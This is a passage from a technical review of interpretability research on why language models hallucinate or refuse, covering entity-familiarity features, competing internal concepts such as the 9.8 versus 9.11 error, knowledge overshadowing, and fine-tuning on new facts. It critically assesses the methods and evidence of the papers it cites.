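Whether refusal is the default depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default and needs a trigger to refuse. All 147 refusals in one of its comparisons concerned matters after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the trigger seems to be a recent date rather than an unfamiliar name. Among 32,768 autoencoder features, one promoted the opening token of a refusal, but none marked a made-up answer. The paper presents this as a reversal of what Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, but the evidence for a default refusal comes from Claude. Gemma 2 2B often answers questions about unknown entities without any steering, as it did for Leo Barnhorst.

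Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, compared twelve models from four families, including Google's Gemma 4 and two families adapted to Polish. The main dataset contains 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, from very obscure to very popular, and 240 invented ones. Probes trained on the activity at the end of a question such as "Who is X?" distinguished real entities from invented ones in all four families. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that ever refused to answer.

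Qwen3-14B's internal activity differs between invented and real names, yet the model answers questions about obscure Polish figures confidently and is almost always wrong. Even for the most popular tenth of entities, a language model graded only 16% of its answers as correct. A model can therefore have a usable signal that a name is unfamiliar and still hallucinate, because nothing in its training has connected that signal to a refusal. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that recognition features already exist in base models.

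In Gemma-4-12B, the representation of familiarity does affect refusal. In an experiment with an earlier, smaller dataset, Brzezinka steered the model along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to 0%. Ferrando and colleagues obtained only a slight reduction in refusals about unknown entities with one autoencoder feature.

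Familiarity also reflects the text a model was trained on. In the models adapted to Polish, the probe's score rose with the number of visits to an entity's Polish Wikipedia page (correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text raised it from 0.10 to 0.28 in Mistral-NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, familiarity seems to be a matter of degree, so dividing entities into known and unknown looks too coarse.

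The language of the question made little difference. A probe trained on Polish questions kept 96% to 101% of its accuracy when Brzezinka replaced "Kim jest" with "Who is" and left the name unchanged. On names that were not in its training data, the probe kept at least 98% of its accuracy in the Polish Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in Gemma 4. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) found signals for known and unknown questions in the middle to upper-middle layers for each language it tested. The differences between languages were roughly linear, so the researchers could carry the signal from one language to another without retraining the model.

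There is less evidence on steering across languages. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes informal tests with the base model in English and Arabic. One test activated 4,697 features on a prompt about Michael Batkin that were normally active for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin. Activating them at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer, but at five times normal strength the probability fell to 1.6%. In Arabic, a similar intervention worked at normal strength but failed at double strength.

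The post presents this as evidence that recognition features can cause hallucination, but the features that are active only for Jordan probably include some for basketball. Adding those would make the answer more likely whether or not the model recognised the name. The controls are also evidence against a small recognition circuit. Ablating all 4,697 features on the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, about as much as ablating the same number of random features. Ablating only the 106 features shared by three famous people lowered the probability by 1.8%.

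### Two ways recognition can fail

Entity recognition could lead to a wrong answer in two ways. In a familiar-name error, the model recognises the name and answers although it doesn't have the fact. In blocked recall, the model has the fact but doesn't recognise the name, so it can't retrieve the fact. Failed recognition would usually cause a needless refusal, but a model that answers anyway could get the answer wrong. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether a model has a fact and whether it expresses it.

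Only in blocked recall does the model know the answer but still get it wrong. Lindsey and colleagues assume that Claude had no reliable memory of Karpathy's papers. If so, its answer about them was a familiar-name error, and better recognition would have led it to decline to answer rather than give the right title.

There is reasonable evidence that a model can hallucinate because a name is familiar. In Claude, activating "known answer" features turned refusals about Batkin and Batson into hallucinations, and inhibiting them turned the Karpathy hallucination into a refusal. In a different model, Brzezinka's steering removed all refusals about unknown entities. There is no measure of how many ordinary hallucinations arise this way, since Lindsey and colleagues traced only one natural error to these features, the one about Karpathy.

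Training models to refuse questions offers some indirect evidence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false answers into those that draw on a model's associations with the subject and those that don't. The researchers trained a Llama model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced false answers of the second kind, while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those whose false answers drew on associations. When it was trained to refuse questions with association-based errors instead, it refused 33% of new questions of that type.

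The paper attributes the difference to the model's internal activity, which is similar across errors that don't involve associations but varies by subject in errors that do. One would expect this if a familiar subject makes it harder for the model to notice that a particular fact is missing. But some of these errors could come from a competing concept, such as a strong association with the wrong award or city, and the refusal rates don't separate the two causes.

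There is much less evidence for blocked recall. The "unknown" feature fires on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", and adding that feature reduces later heads' attention to a name. If the reduction were large enough, a model might fail to retrieve "basketball" even though it has stored the fact that Michael Jordan played it. No experiment described here has traced this sequence from an unrecognised name to a wrong answer.

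In Brzezinka's experiments, Gemma-4-12B refused to answer questions about seven of 42 well-known Polish athletes, mostly those for whom its familiarity signal was weak. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since in the larger dataset, when the model did answer questions about the most popular tenth of entities, only about 25% of its answers were correct.

Che and Li tested blocked recall more directly by replacing the common names of known entities with rare aliases. For example, a model might give Pelé's birthplace correctly but get it wrong when asked about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, his full name. The models answered more accurately when given the common names. Raising the "known" feature for an alias to its value for the common name did not recover any of this accuracy, though it should have recovered some if weak recognition were blocking recall. Other recognition features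 might matter, but the result fits better with a problem earlier in recall, where the model fails to connect the alias with the person and so never retrieves the person's attributes.

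## Experiments on competing concepts inside the model

A model that fails to connect the name Edson Arantes do Nascimento with Pelé never retrieves his birthplace. In a competition between concepts, the right answer does become active, but something else raises the score of a wrong answer by more. Every attention head and MLP contributes to the score of each token, so apart from a final rescaling the outcome depends on a sum over all of them:

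score(wrong) − score(right) = Σ (contribution to wrong − contribution to right)

The wrong answer wins if the total is positive.

One way to test whether the model knows the right answer is to weaken the competitor and see which answer replaces it. Suppose the right answer scores 8, a competitor scores 9 and every other answer scores 5 or less. Taking 5 points from the competitor lets the right answer win. If the model doesn't know the fact, the right answer scores about 5, the same as many wrong answers, so weakening the competitor mostly produces a different wrong answer. The test needs questions with many possible answers, because with only two, weakening one always helps the other, whether or not the model knew which was right.

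Competing concepts differ in what they share with the right answer. Einstein and Fermi are related in meaning, since both were physicists. A Bible verse numbered 9:11 shares only its written form with the decimal 9.11. Elon Musk and Elon Ganor, a lesser-known technology entrepreneur, share a first name and an occupation. A memorised fact can also compete with text in the prompt, for example if the prompt states that Google developed the iPhone. Which one the model should follow depends on the task. A summary should follow its source even if the source is wrong, so a memorised fact that overrides the source causes an intrinsic hallucination.

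### Bible verses and decimals

The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B sometimes outputs the false statement that 9.8 is less than 9.11. The research organisation Transluce investigated this error in 2024 with Monitor, its interface for examining a model's neurons. Transluce had used a language model to write a description of each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Monitor finds the neurons that matter most on a given prompt and groups those with similar descriptions. The user can then switch off a group.

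For this question, the groups included neurons for Bible verses, September 11th and gravity. Gravity accelerates falling objects at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and Americans write the date of the 2001 attacks as 9/11. Bible verses and dates both wrongly suggest that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11, since verse 9:8 comes before verse 9:11 and 8 September comes before 11 September. When Transluce switched off the Bible-verse neurons, the model's accuracy at comparing numbers rose by 21 percentage points.

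The gain shows that these neurons contribute to the errors, but they could do so for several reasons. Each comparison has only two answers, so the result depends on which pairs are tested. If the number with more digits is always the smaller one, as with 9.8 and 9.11, any change that makes the model choose the longer number less often will improve its score. Removing the same number of random neurons would show whether general disturbance has this effect. Removing neurons that respond to other numbers with separators, such as dates or software versions, would show whether Bible verses matter in particular. Testing pairs such as 9.3 and 9.7 would also help, because removing the verse neurons should not improve accuracy when verses and decimals have the same order.

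*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to tokenisation. The model often reads 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it may compare only the last tokens. Neurons that treat the digits after a separator as a whole number would be useful for Bible verses and would also cause this mistake, so Transluce's description of them could be accurate but too narrow.

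Models may also represent numbers digit by digit instead of by their overall size. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. The model chose the wrong number in 8% of pairs that differed in the hundreds digit and 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit. If it compared overall size, it should make far fewer errors when the numbers differ by several hundred than when they differ by a few units.

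Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the prompt's format also matters. The same Llama model always answered 9.11 in a question-and-answer format but always answered correctly in a simpler format. Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the simpler format into the question-and-answer format corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction caused the error. Doing this at layer 9 or 11 didn't work. Sandoval concludes that features which detect the format outweigh features which compare magnitudes. These competing concepts differ from the ones found with Monitor.

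Sandoval tested five pairs of decimals in which comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers gives the wrong answer, so the verse-order and last-token explanations both predict five errors. In the question-and-answer format, the model got only two pairs wrong: 9.8 and 9.11, and 10.9 and 10.11. It correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a general rule about verses or tokens doesn't explain why both errors involved a number ending in .11. The layer 10 repair also corrected only one of the two errors.

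Some of Sandoval's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The study repeated each test 1,000 times, but the model always chose the most likely token, so the repetitions add almost nothing to a single trial. Sandoval says the two formats diverge at layer 25, where the token "9" becomes likely in the simple format. Both 9.8 and 9.11 begin with that token, so its probability doesn't show which number the model is more likely to choose. Sandoval also reports that any eight even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, while odd-numbered heads never worked. Head numbering is arbitrary, so this pattern would need to recur in other models before anyone could treat it as a principle.

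Competition between concepts can explain these errors only if the model also represents the right answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, provide some evidence that it does, from comparisons such as 5.7 × 10² with 580. A probe trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B identified the larger number in 95% of pairs, but the model itself was right in only 55%, little better than chance. This gap doesn't prove that a competing concept caused the errors, because a habit of choosing by position can also override the right answer. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number regardless of its value, although their probes were even more accurate (98% and 96%). Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show what the models represent, but not whether they use it.

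### Drift towards the wrong meaning

Distributional Semantics Tracing is meant to show a competing concept taking over from one layer of the model to the next. The paper of the same name (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) applies the method mainly to short questions about ambiguous words. For example, a model reads about a trunk in a forest and is asked whether the trunk is a car part. It should answer no, but may answer yes because "trunk" also means the boot of a car.

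At each layer, the method takes the residual stream at the position where the answer will appear and measures how well it matches each word in the vocabulary. The best-matching words become points on a map. To connect word *v* to word *w*, the researchers find the token in the prompt that most supports *v*, replace it with an unrelated one and run the model again:

strength of link from v to w = P(w | original prompt) − P(w | changed prompt)

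For instance, if replacing "forest" makes "No" less likely, the map links "forest" to "No".

The links reveal less about the model's internal processing than they seem to. A link doesn't show that one concept activated the other inside the model, because changing a word in the prompt can affect the two concepts separately. The probabilities also come from the final output, even in a map of an early layer. The layer affects only which words appear in the map and which token the researchers replace.

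Bhatia and colleagues then divide the words on each map into those that fit the intended meaning and those that fit the competing one. The contextual alignment score (CAS) is

CAS = alignment with fitting words / alignment with all words on the map

where alignment is the absolute cosine between a word's direction and the residual stream. Three layers mark the takeover: the "onset" layer, where CAS begins a sustained fall, the "inversion" layer, where it drops below 0.8, and the "commitment" layer, after which it stays low. (The commitment layer is a depth in the network, unlike the commitment step, which is a token in the answer.)

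The commitment layer varies between prompts. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B had to interpret "bank" in a prompt that mentioned a river. Words about rivers dominated the map at layer 15, but financial words had largely displaced them by layer 23 and still dominated at layer 27. Bhatia and colleagues say that by then the model has effectively locked in the wrong meaning. However, they identify the commitment layer by looking back from later layers, which doesn't show that the answer could no longer change. Testing that would require strengthening the river meaning after the commitment layer. The inversion threshold is also lenient, since at a score just under 0.8 the fitting words still account for nearly four-fifths of the alignment.

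Lower CAS at the final layer was associated with a higher error rate (correlation −0.86). But the model computes its output from the final layer, so a residual stream that matches the wrong answer there will tend to produce it. A score from an earlier layer would be a better test of whether drift predicts errors.

Bhatia and colleagues also compared explanations from their method with those from nine others, using four models of up to about a billion parameters. Language models rated how faithfully each explanation described the cause of an answer, and the new method averaged 0.71 against 0.59 for the best alternative. The rating models were given the prompt, the answer, the correct label and the explanation, but not the tested model's internal activity. Four of the ten points were for describing a plausible mechanism, so an explanation could score well even if it was wrong about how the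 model produced the answer.

The method's account of factual errors relies on a single detailed example. Given a description of Elon Ganor, the model answered "Elon Musk", and the map at the last layer was full of words associated with Musk. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the strength of the Musk concept to how often he appears in training data. They don't show that the model could identify Ganor in any other context, so it may never have learned who he is. They also didn't remove the concept of Musk from the model's activity to see whether Ganor would replace him. They warn that such maps can create an "interpretability illusion" and need other evidence to support them.

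### A false statement in the prompt against a memorised fact

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple", and these two mechanisms compete. GPT-2 favoured the copied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia in about 70%.

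Because the competing words are known in advance, the researchers could calculate how much each component favoured one over the other:

Δ = contribution to the copied word − contribution to the true answer

In GPT-2, this difference was close to zero in the first five layers. Later attention layers favoured the copied word more strongly than the MLPs did. Two heads in the last two layers worked against the copied word and made up about 70% of the contributions in favour of the true answer. Surprisingly, they attended to "Google" rather than to the iPhone, and they mainly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise the score of "Apple".

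Multiplying these two heads' attention to the copied word by five raised the share of prompts on which the true answer scored higher than the copied word from 4% to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia raised this share from 30% to 50%.

The models also favored the true answer over the copied word more often when the two were similar in meaning. In the most similar cases, Pythia did so almost 45% of the time. Ortu and colleagues conclude that similar words confuse models more easily. Here "confusion" means stating a true fact when the prompt has redefined it, so the result concerns interference between related concepts more than false answers.

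Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings for both models but found a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had intended to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but in the GPT-2 dataset, the true answer was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. For many of the rest, the copied word may have faced little competition because the model didn't know the answer. After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still found a large effect in GPT-2.

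The table gives their counts of each kind of GPT-2 answer before and after strengthening the two heads, showing what replaces the competitor when it is weakened. In the second format, the prompt ends with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, so the model can't simply repeat the earlier sentence.

| Prompt format | Heads | True answer | Copied word | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
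| Repeated sentence | Normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With the repeated sentence, the model gave the copied word on 2,617 fewer prompts and the true answer on 2,418 more, as expected if the true answer had been a close second. With the question, it gave the copied word on 1,996 fewer prompts but the true answer on only 593 more. The model had answered all these questions correctly without the false statement, so suppressing a competitor evidently doesn't guarantee that the right answer takes its place, even when the model has encoded it. Simply asking a question also raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as strengthening the heads did.

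Prompts about vehicles and about computers and electronics made up over half of the original dataset. Nearly all of them were about which company made a product, and most of the product names began with the company's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". The model could find the true answer in the prompt, so these were partly competitions between two words in the text. Strengthening the heads made true answers the majority in these two categories and in internet and telecommunications. In every other category, the copied word still won most of the time.

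In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the copied word. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. The competition may involve more components in Llama, or the method of reading scores from intermediate layers may be less reliable for this model.

### When the answer is in the prompt

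In ordinary use, the text in the prompt is usually right, and a model can go wrong by ignoring it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied this problem in Llama 2 7B, using 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt included the answer among up to 20 facts from a database, written as lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". Li and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination if it shared too few words with the right answer.

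They measured how strongly attention concentrated on the facts connecting the question to its answer, and how closely the model's internal activity matched the supplied evidence. The second measure, the semantic alignment score, compares the vector *h* for each answer token with a vector *g* for each supporting fact:

alignment = the highest cosine similarity between h and any g, averaged over the answer tokens

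Li and colleagues then divided the replies into four groups by splitting each measure at its median. Hallucination was least common (5%) when alignment was high and attention was broad, and most common (22%) when alignment was low and attention was broad. They conclude that when the feed-forward layers (MLPs) fail to represent the evidence, the model reverts to what it memorised in training.

Their measurements don't show this reversion. The vector *h* comes from the residual stream near the end of the network, so it includes the output of attention heads as well as MLPs. A low score means the activity doesn't closely resemble any of the supplied facts, which could happen if the model was recalling another answer or guessing. Asking the same questions without the facts would help separate these cases, because a model that reverts to memory should often give the same wrong answer with or without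 them.

Alignment is also only weakly related to errors. Its correlation with correct answers was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. On questions that required two connected facts, errors depended more on attention than on alignment. Replies with low alignment were wrong 54% of the time if attention was concentrated and 18% if it was broad. Replies with high alignment and concentrated attention were wrong 36% of the time. On questions about tables, all four combinations of alignment and attention had error rates between 81% and 88%.

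Li and colleagues describe concentrated attention as reliance on a shortcut, but in a question that needs one fact, the "shortcut" is the line that contains the right answer, so attending to it should normally help. A detector they trained on both measures reached an AUC of 0.83 for Llama 2 and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B. They calculated the measures by using the correct answer to select the relevant facts, so the detector can't run in this form on questions whose answers are unknown, and its performance may partly reflect that extra information. They acknowledge that the study is observational and that interventions could clarify what happens.

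### Labels, neurons and chosen examples

The main doubt about the Monitor result is whether the neurons represent Bible verses. A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, partly because of superposition, so switching it off removes all of them. However, Transluce switched off a whole group of neurons, and if their other functions differ, the one they share is the most likely cause of the improvement. That inference fails if they also share a function missing from the label, such as reading the digits after a separator as a whole number.

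A language model wrote the label. Transluce compared a sample of its automatic descriptions with ones written by people, and the automatic ones scored slightly higher on average (0.61 against 0.55), which suggests that using a human annotator wouldn't solve the problem. But the scoring was automatic too, and a description of the passages that activate a neuron may not capture its effect on a comparison of decimals. Testing whether the label correctly predicts new errors would be a better check. If the neurons really promote verse order, mentioning the Bible in the prompt should make the error more common, and saying that the numbers are prices should make it rarer.

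Researchers may also choose cases because they make a good story. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *introducing transluce a letter from the founders* describes a similar discovery. Llama answered that "berry" contains no Rs, and the reader found active neurons for Indian cities and currency, presumably because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two. This question has more than two possible answers, so the correction is slightly more informative than a corrected choice between 9.8 and 9.11. But nobody knows how many other groups of neurons would have had the same effect, or how many similar attempts failed and went unreported.

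Lindsey and colleagues argue that one well-tested example is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. Estimating how common the mechanism is requires a broad sample, which even a large dataset may not provide. Ortu and colleagues tested thousands of prompts, but they kept only answers that fit in one token, and product names that contain the maker's name were heavily overrepresented.

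## Training experiments on common facts displacing rare ones

Weakening a concept inside a trained model can show that it contributed to an error, but not how training made it strong. Researchers who write the training data themselves can vary how often each fact appears and measure how the errors change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied overshadowing this way in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. Their training data contained no contradictions, yet the models often answered questions about a rare fact with a common one.

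### Pairs of facts with shared wording

Zhang and colleagues paired common statements with rare ones that share much of their wording but have a different answer. In their opening example, a model completes "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un, a politician, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". They varied three quantities:

- Relative popularity (P) is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones.
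- Relative length (L) is the length of the shared and distinctive wording together, divided by the length of the distinctive wording. In the example, "singer" is distinctive and the other six words are common to both statements, so L = 7.
- Model size (S) is the number of parameters.

They measured errors as a ratio of two probabilities:

R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

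If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, R is 50%. Other wrong answers don't count toward R.

In the main experiment, the statements were strings of randomly chosen tokens, so the models could not rely on meaning or earlier knowledge. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and S from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The main text describes training every model from scratch, but an appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the same data, so some of the larger models may have started from pretrained weights. The paper gives two different sizes for the dataset, 1.96 million and 19.6 million tokens.

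In the examples given in the paper, each set contains one rare statement, while the number of common ones rises from 2 to 100. The model therefore trains on the rare statement about equally often at every ratio, so a rise in errors must come from more exposure to the common ones. This distinguishes overshadowing from generally poor recall of rare facts.

### The log-linear law

The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

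R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where the lines reach zero. Every tenfold increase in P should therefore add the same number of percentage points to R. Zhang and colleagues varied one quantity at a time, so the formulas don't show how the three combine.

In an earlier paper by the same group, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about where invented events took place. The table uses their results to compare R at four ratios with a straight line through the first and last values.

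| P | Llama 2 7B, measured | Llama 2 7B, line | GPT-J, measured | GPT-J, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 59.4% | 60.4% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| 50 | 67.8% | 67.4% | 52.4% | 61.8% |
| 100 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

For Llama, a tenfold increase in P adds 23.2 points, and the line is within about one point of both middle values. The GPT-J line misses its two middle values by seven and nine points. The Llama line would pass 100% at a ratio of about 1,270 to 1, so the relation can hold only over a limited range.

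Zhang and colleagues tested the law on models it was not fitted to by fine-tuning existing models on artificial facts written in English, including dates, locations, negations and simple logic. They predicted the error rates from the lines fitted to the random-token experiments. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, or about four percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

This is a good result for a law fitted to meaningless strings. But both datasets follow the same template, and the paper doesn't compare the law with a simpler prediction, such as the average error rate. The law's constants also seem to depend on the task. In the earlier paper, with P at 10, Llama 2 7B had an error rate of 78.5% on random tokens but between 45.7% and 72.7% on four English tasks.

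The effect of model size is the least certain part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models overshadow more because they compress and generalise more. In the earlier random-token results, the average error rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for the largest, and it barely changed across the three sizes in between. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest. The larger models could easily have stored such a small dataset but still made many errors, so limited memory, the cause in Guo and Li's theorem, is an unlikely explanation.

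Zhang and colleagues also derive a theoretical bound on the model's error for the common fact. The bound falls as P and L rise, and they interpret this as over-generalisation from the common fact. But the bound doesn't cover the rare fact or predict a logarithmic relation.

### Whether the model learned the rare fact

A wrong answer in these experiments could still mean that the model never learned the rare statement. A decoding method that Zhang and colleagues designed to reduce hallucination helps to settle this. It masks the distinctive words and subtracts the score that each answer gets without them:

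score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the distinctive words masked)

Suppose the question asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. "Yoshua Bengio", a Canadian, is a likely answer with or without the word "African", so the subtraction removes most of his score. A name that is more likely when the question includes "African" keeps more of its score.

On the random-token questions, this raised accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral 7B, with no further training. Random tokens are very hard to guess, so the models must have encoded at least a quarter of the tested facts without being able to recall them normally. The remaining errors may reflect either failed learning or the limits of the method.

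The evidence from ordinary pretrained models is weaker. OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as outstanding female AI scientists. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones, so missing knowledge could explain this error as well. Another example suggests that prompt length may matter. When a short prompt described a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer description of the box made the word "dead" a smaller part of the prompt, the model answered 50%.

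### Fragments of a prompt that trigger an answer

Zhang and colleagues chose the competing words in advance. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, instead search a prompt for whatever fragment triggers a false answer. A fragment, or subsequence, is a group of tokens in their original order but not necessarily next to each other. Its association with an output is

Ψ(output, fragment) = log [p(output | fragment in the prompt) / p(output)]

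If fragments act independently, their associations with each answer add together. Assuming both answers are about equally likely initially, the model gives the wrong answer if that answer's total is higher. For example, a prompt about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El" should lead to Elvis Crespo, but OLMo may write "Elton John". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because he wrote songs for that film.

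To find a trigger, Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They then build fragments one token at a time, keeping the 20 with the strongest association at each step. Finally, they insert the best fragment into unrelated text, including random tokens, and count how often the same false output recurs.

Fragments half as long as the prompt reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% in OLMo 7B. The best standard attribution method reached 19.8% and 27.5%. In one case, GPT-4o received a link to a preprint but described a different, famous paper on the Adam optimisation method. Pieces of the link produced the same answer even when the rest of the prompt was nonsense.

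These tests show that a fragment of the prompt can be enough to cause the error. But replacing the rest of the prompt also removes the words that point to the right answer, so the tests don't show that the fragment overrides an answer the model could otherwise recall.

Sun and colleagues then searched OLMo's training data, about 400 million documents. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing the fragment also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment reproduced the error. A possible reason, based on their analysis of a simplified network, is that training corrects an association in proportion to how often its fragment occurs, so rare associations receive little correction.

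However, the correlation could arise even if the fragment has no influence, because a common output, such as a small number, will appear in many documents and in many of the model's answers anyway. Dividing by the output's overall frequency, as in the definition of Ψ, would remove this effect. Proving the link to the training text would require retraining the model without those documents.

### The popularity of wrong answers

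Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for the same pattern in questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured an entity's popularity by its links across the language editions of Wikipedia, and its association with the entity in the question by the number of articles that mention both. About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, and 20% to 40% appeared more often with the entity in the question. The ranges for five other models were 44% to 79% and 5% to 47%.

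The first set of figures is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model picked a director at random from the same pool as the right answers, its choice would be more popular than the right one about half the time. The baseline is higher if models tend to fail on questions with obscure answers, because most alternatives are then more popular. Ni and colleagues don't report the proper baseline, which is how often a random answer of the same type is more popular than the right one for the questions that the model got wrong.

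For birthplaces, ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than its right ones, with median popularities of 186 and 75. For films, the wrong answers were less popular, with medians of 5 and 21. Only 13% of the wrong birthplaces were distinct, so the model kept naming the same cities. A model that didn't know where a player was born might also guess a large city, so even a result above the base rate wouldn't show that a popular fact had displaced one the model had encoded.

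A fairer baseline for the co-occurrence figures would be a random choice among people associated with the film. A random director would almost never appear alongside a particular film, so 20% is far above chance, but the film's producer or actors would appear alongside it often. In the five other models, only 5% to 10% of wrong directors co-occurred with the film more often than the right one did. Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

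### Fine-tuning on new facts

Learning new facts can also interfere with recall of old ones that are worded differently. The main early experiment is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different prompts, recording its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the most likely answer was right for all ten prompts, and as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

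The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they did little harm. After 50 passes, it had memorised them all and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A linear formula described the trade-off:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the examples are known and half unknown, learning all the known ones gives an accuracy of about 40.6%, and then learning all the unknown ones lowers it to 36.4%. In the most extreme case, where the researchers trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes over the training data.

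*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found a similar pattern. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy remained stable when the researchers left out the new facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

The drop in accuracy, which the paper calls forgetting, doesn't show that training erased the old facts. The model may instead have learned to produce answers without relying on them. One sign of this is that the model trained only on unknown facts improved on "weakly known" ones, from 6.5% accuracy at early stopping to 12.2% at the end of training. These are facts for which its most likely answer had always been wrong but an occasional sample was right. Training on answers to which the model assigns low probability may make it less likely to give its original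 top answer, although almost any change to the model could improve such a low score.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the entity in the question, and adding a few known facts late in training largely restored it. A few examples couldn't replace many erased facts, so many of the old facts probably remained encoded. This suggests that the training mainly impaired recall, though it may also have erased some facts. It is less clear whether fine-tuning teaches a model to guess when it would otherwise decline, because Gekhman and colleagues scored only whether answers were correct.

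### From small training runs to frontier models

Small training runs can establish causes that are hard to isolate in a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues show that a competitor can displace a fact even when the training data are consistent and the model has room to store them. But the error rates in these experiments don't apply to frontier models, which are trained on facts in many wordings and can use related knowledge to recall them. Outsiders also can't calculate P for frontier models, because developers rarely publish their training data.

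The size law is especially risky to extrapolate, because it describes what happens when the model grows but the training data stays fixed. Developers usually train larger models on more data, then train them further to follow instructions and sometimes to reason before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, recall improved with size in the Gemma 3 family. This shows that larger models don't necessarily recall facts less well overall. It doesn't contradict the law, because the test questions weren't built around competing pairs.

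Popularity is also harder to define outside a synthetic dataset. Hu and colleagues' results for pairs of scientists suggest that the relevant measure may be how often the training data link a person to a particular fact, rather than how often the person's name appears.

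## Measurements of accuracy along a long answer

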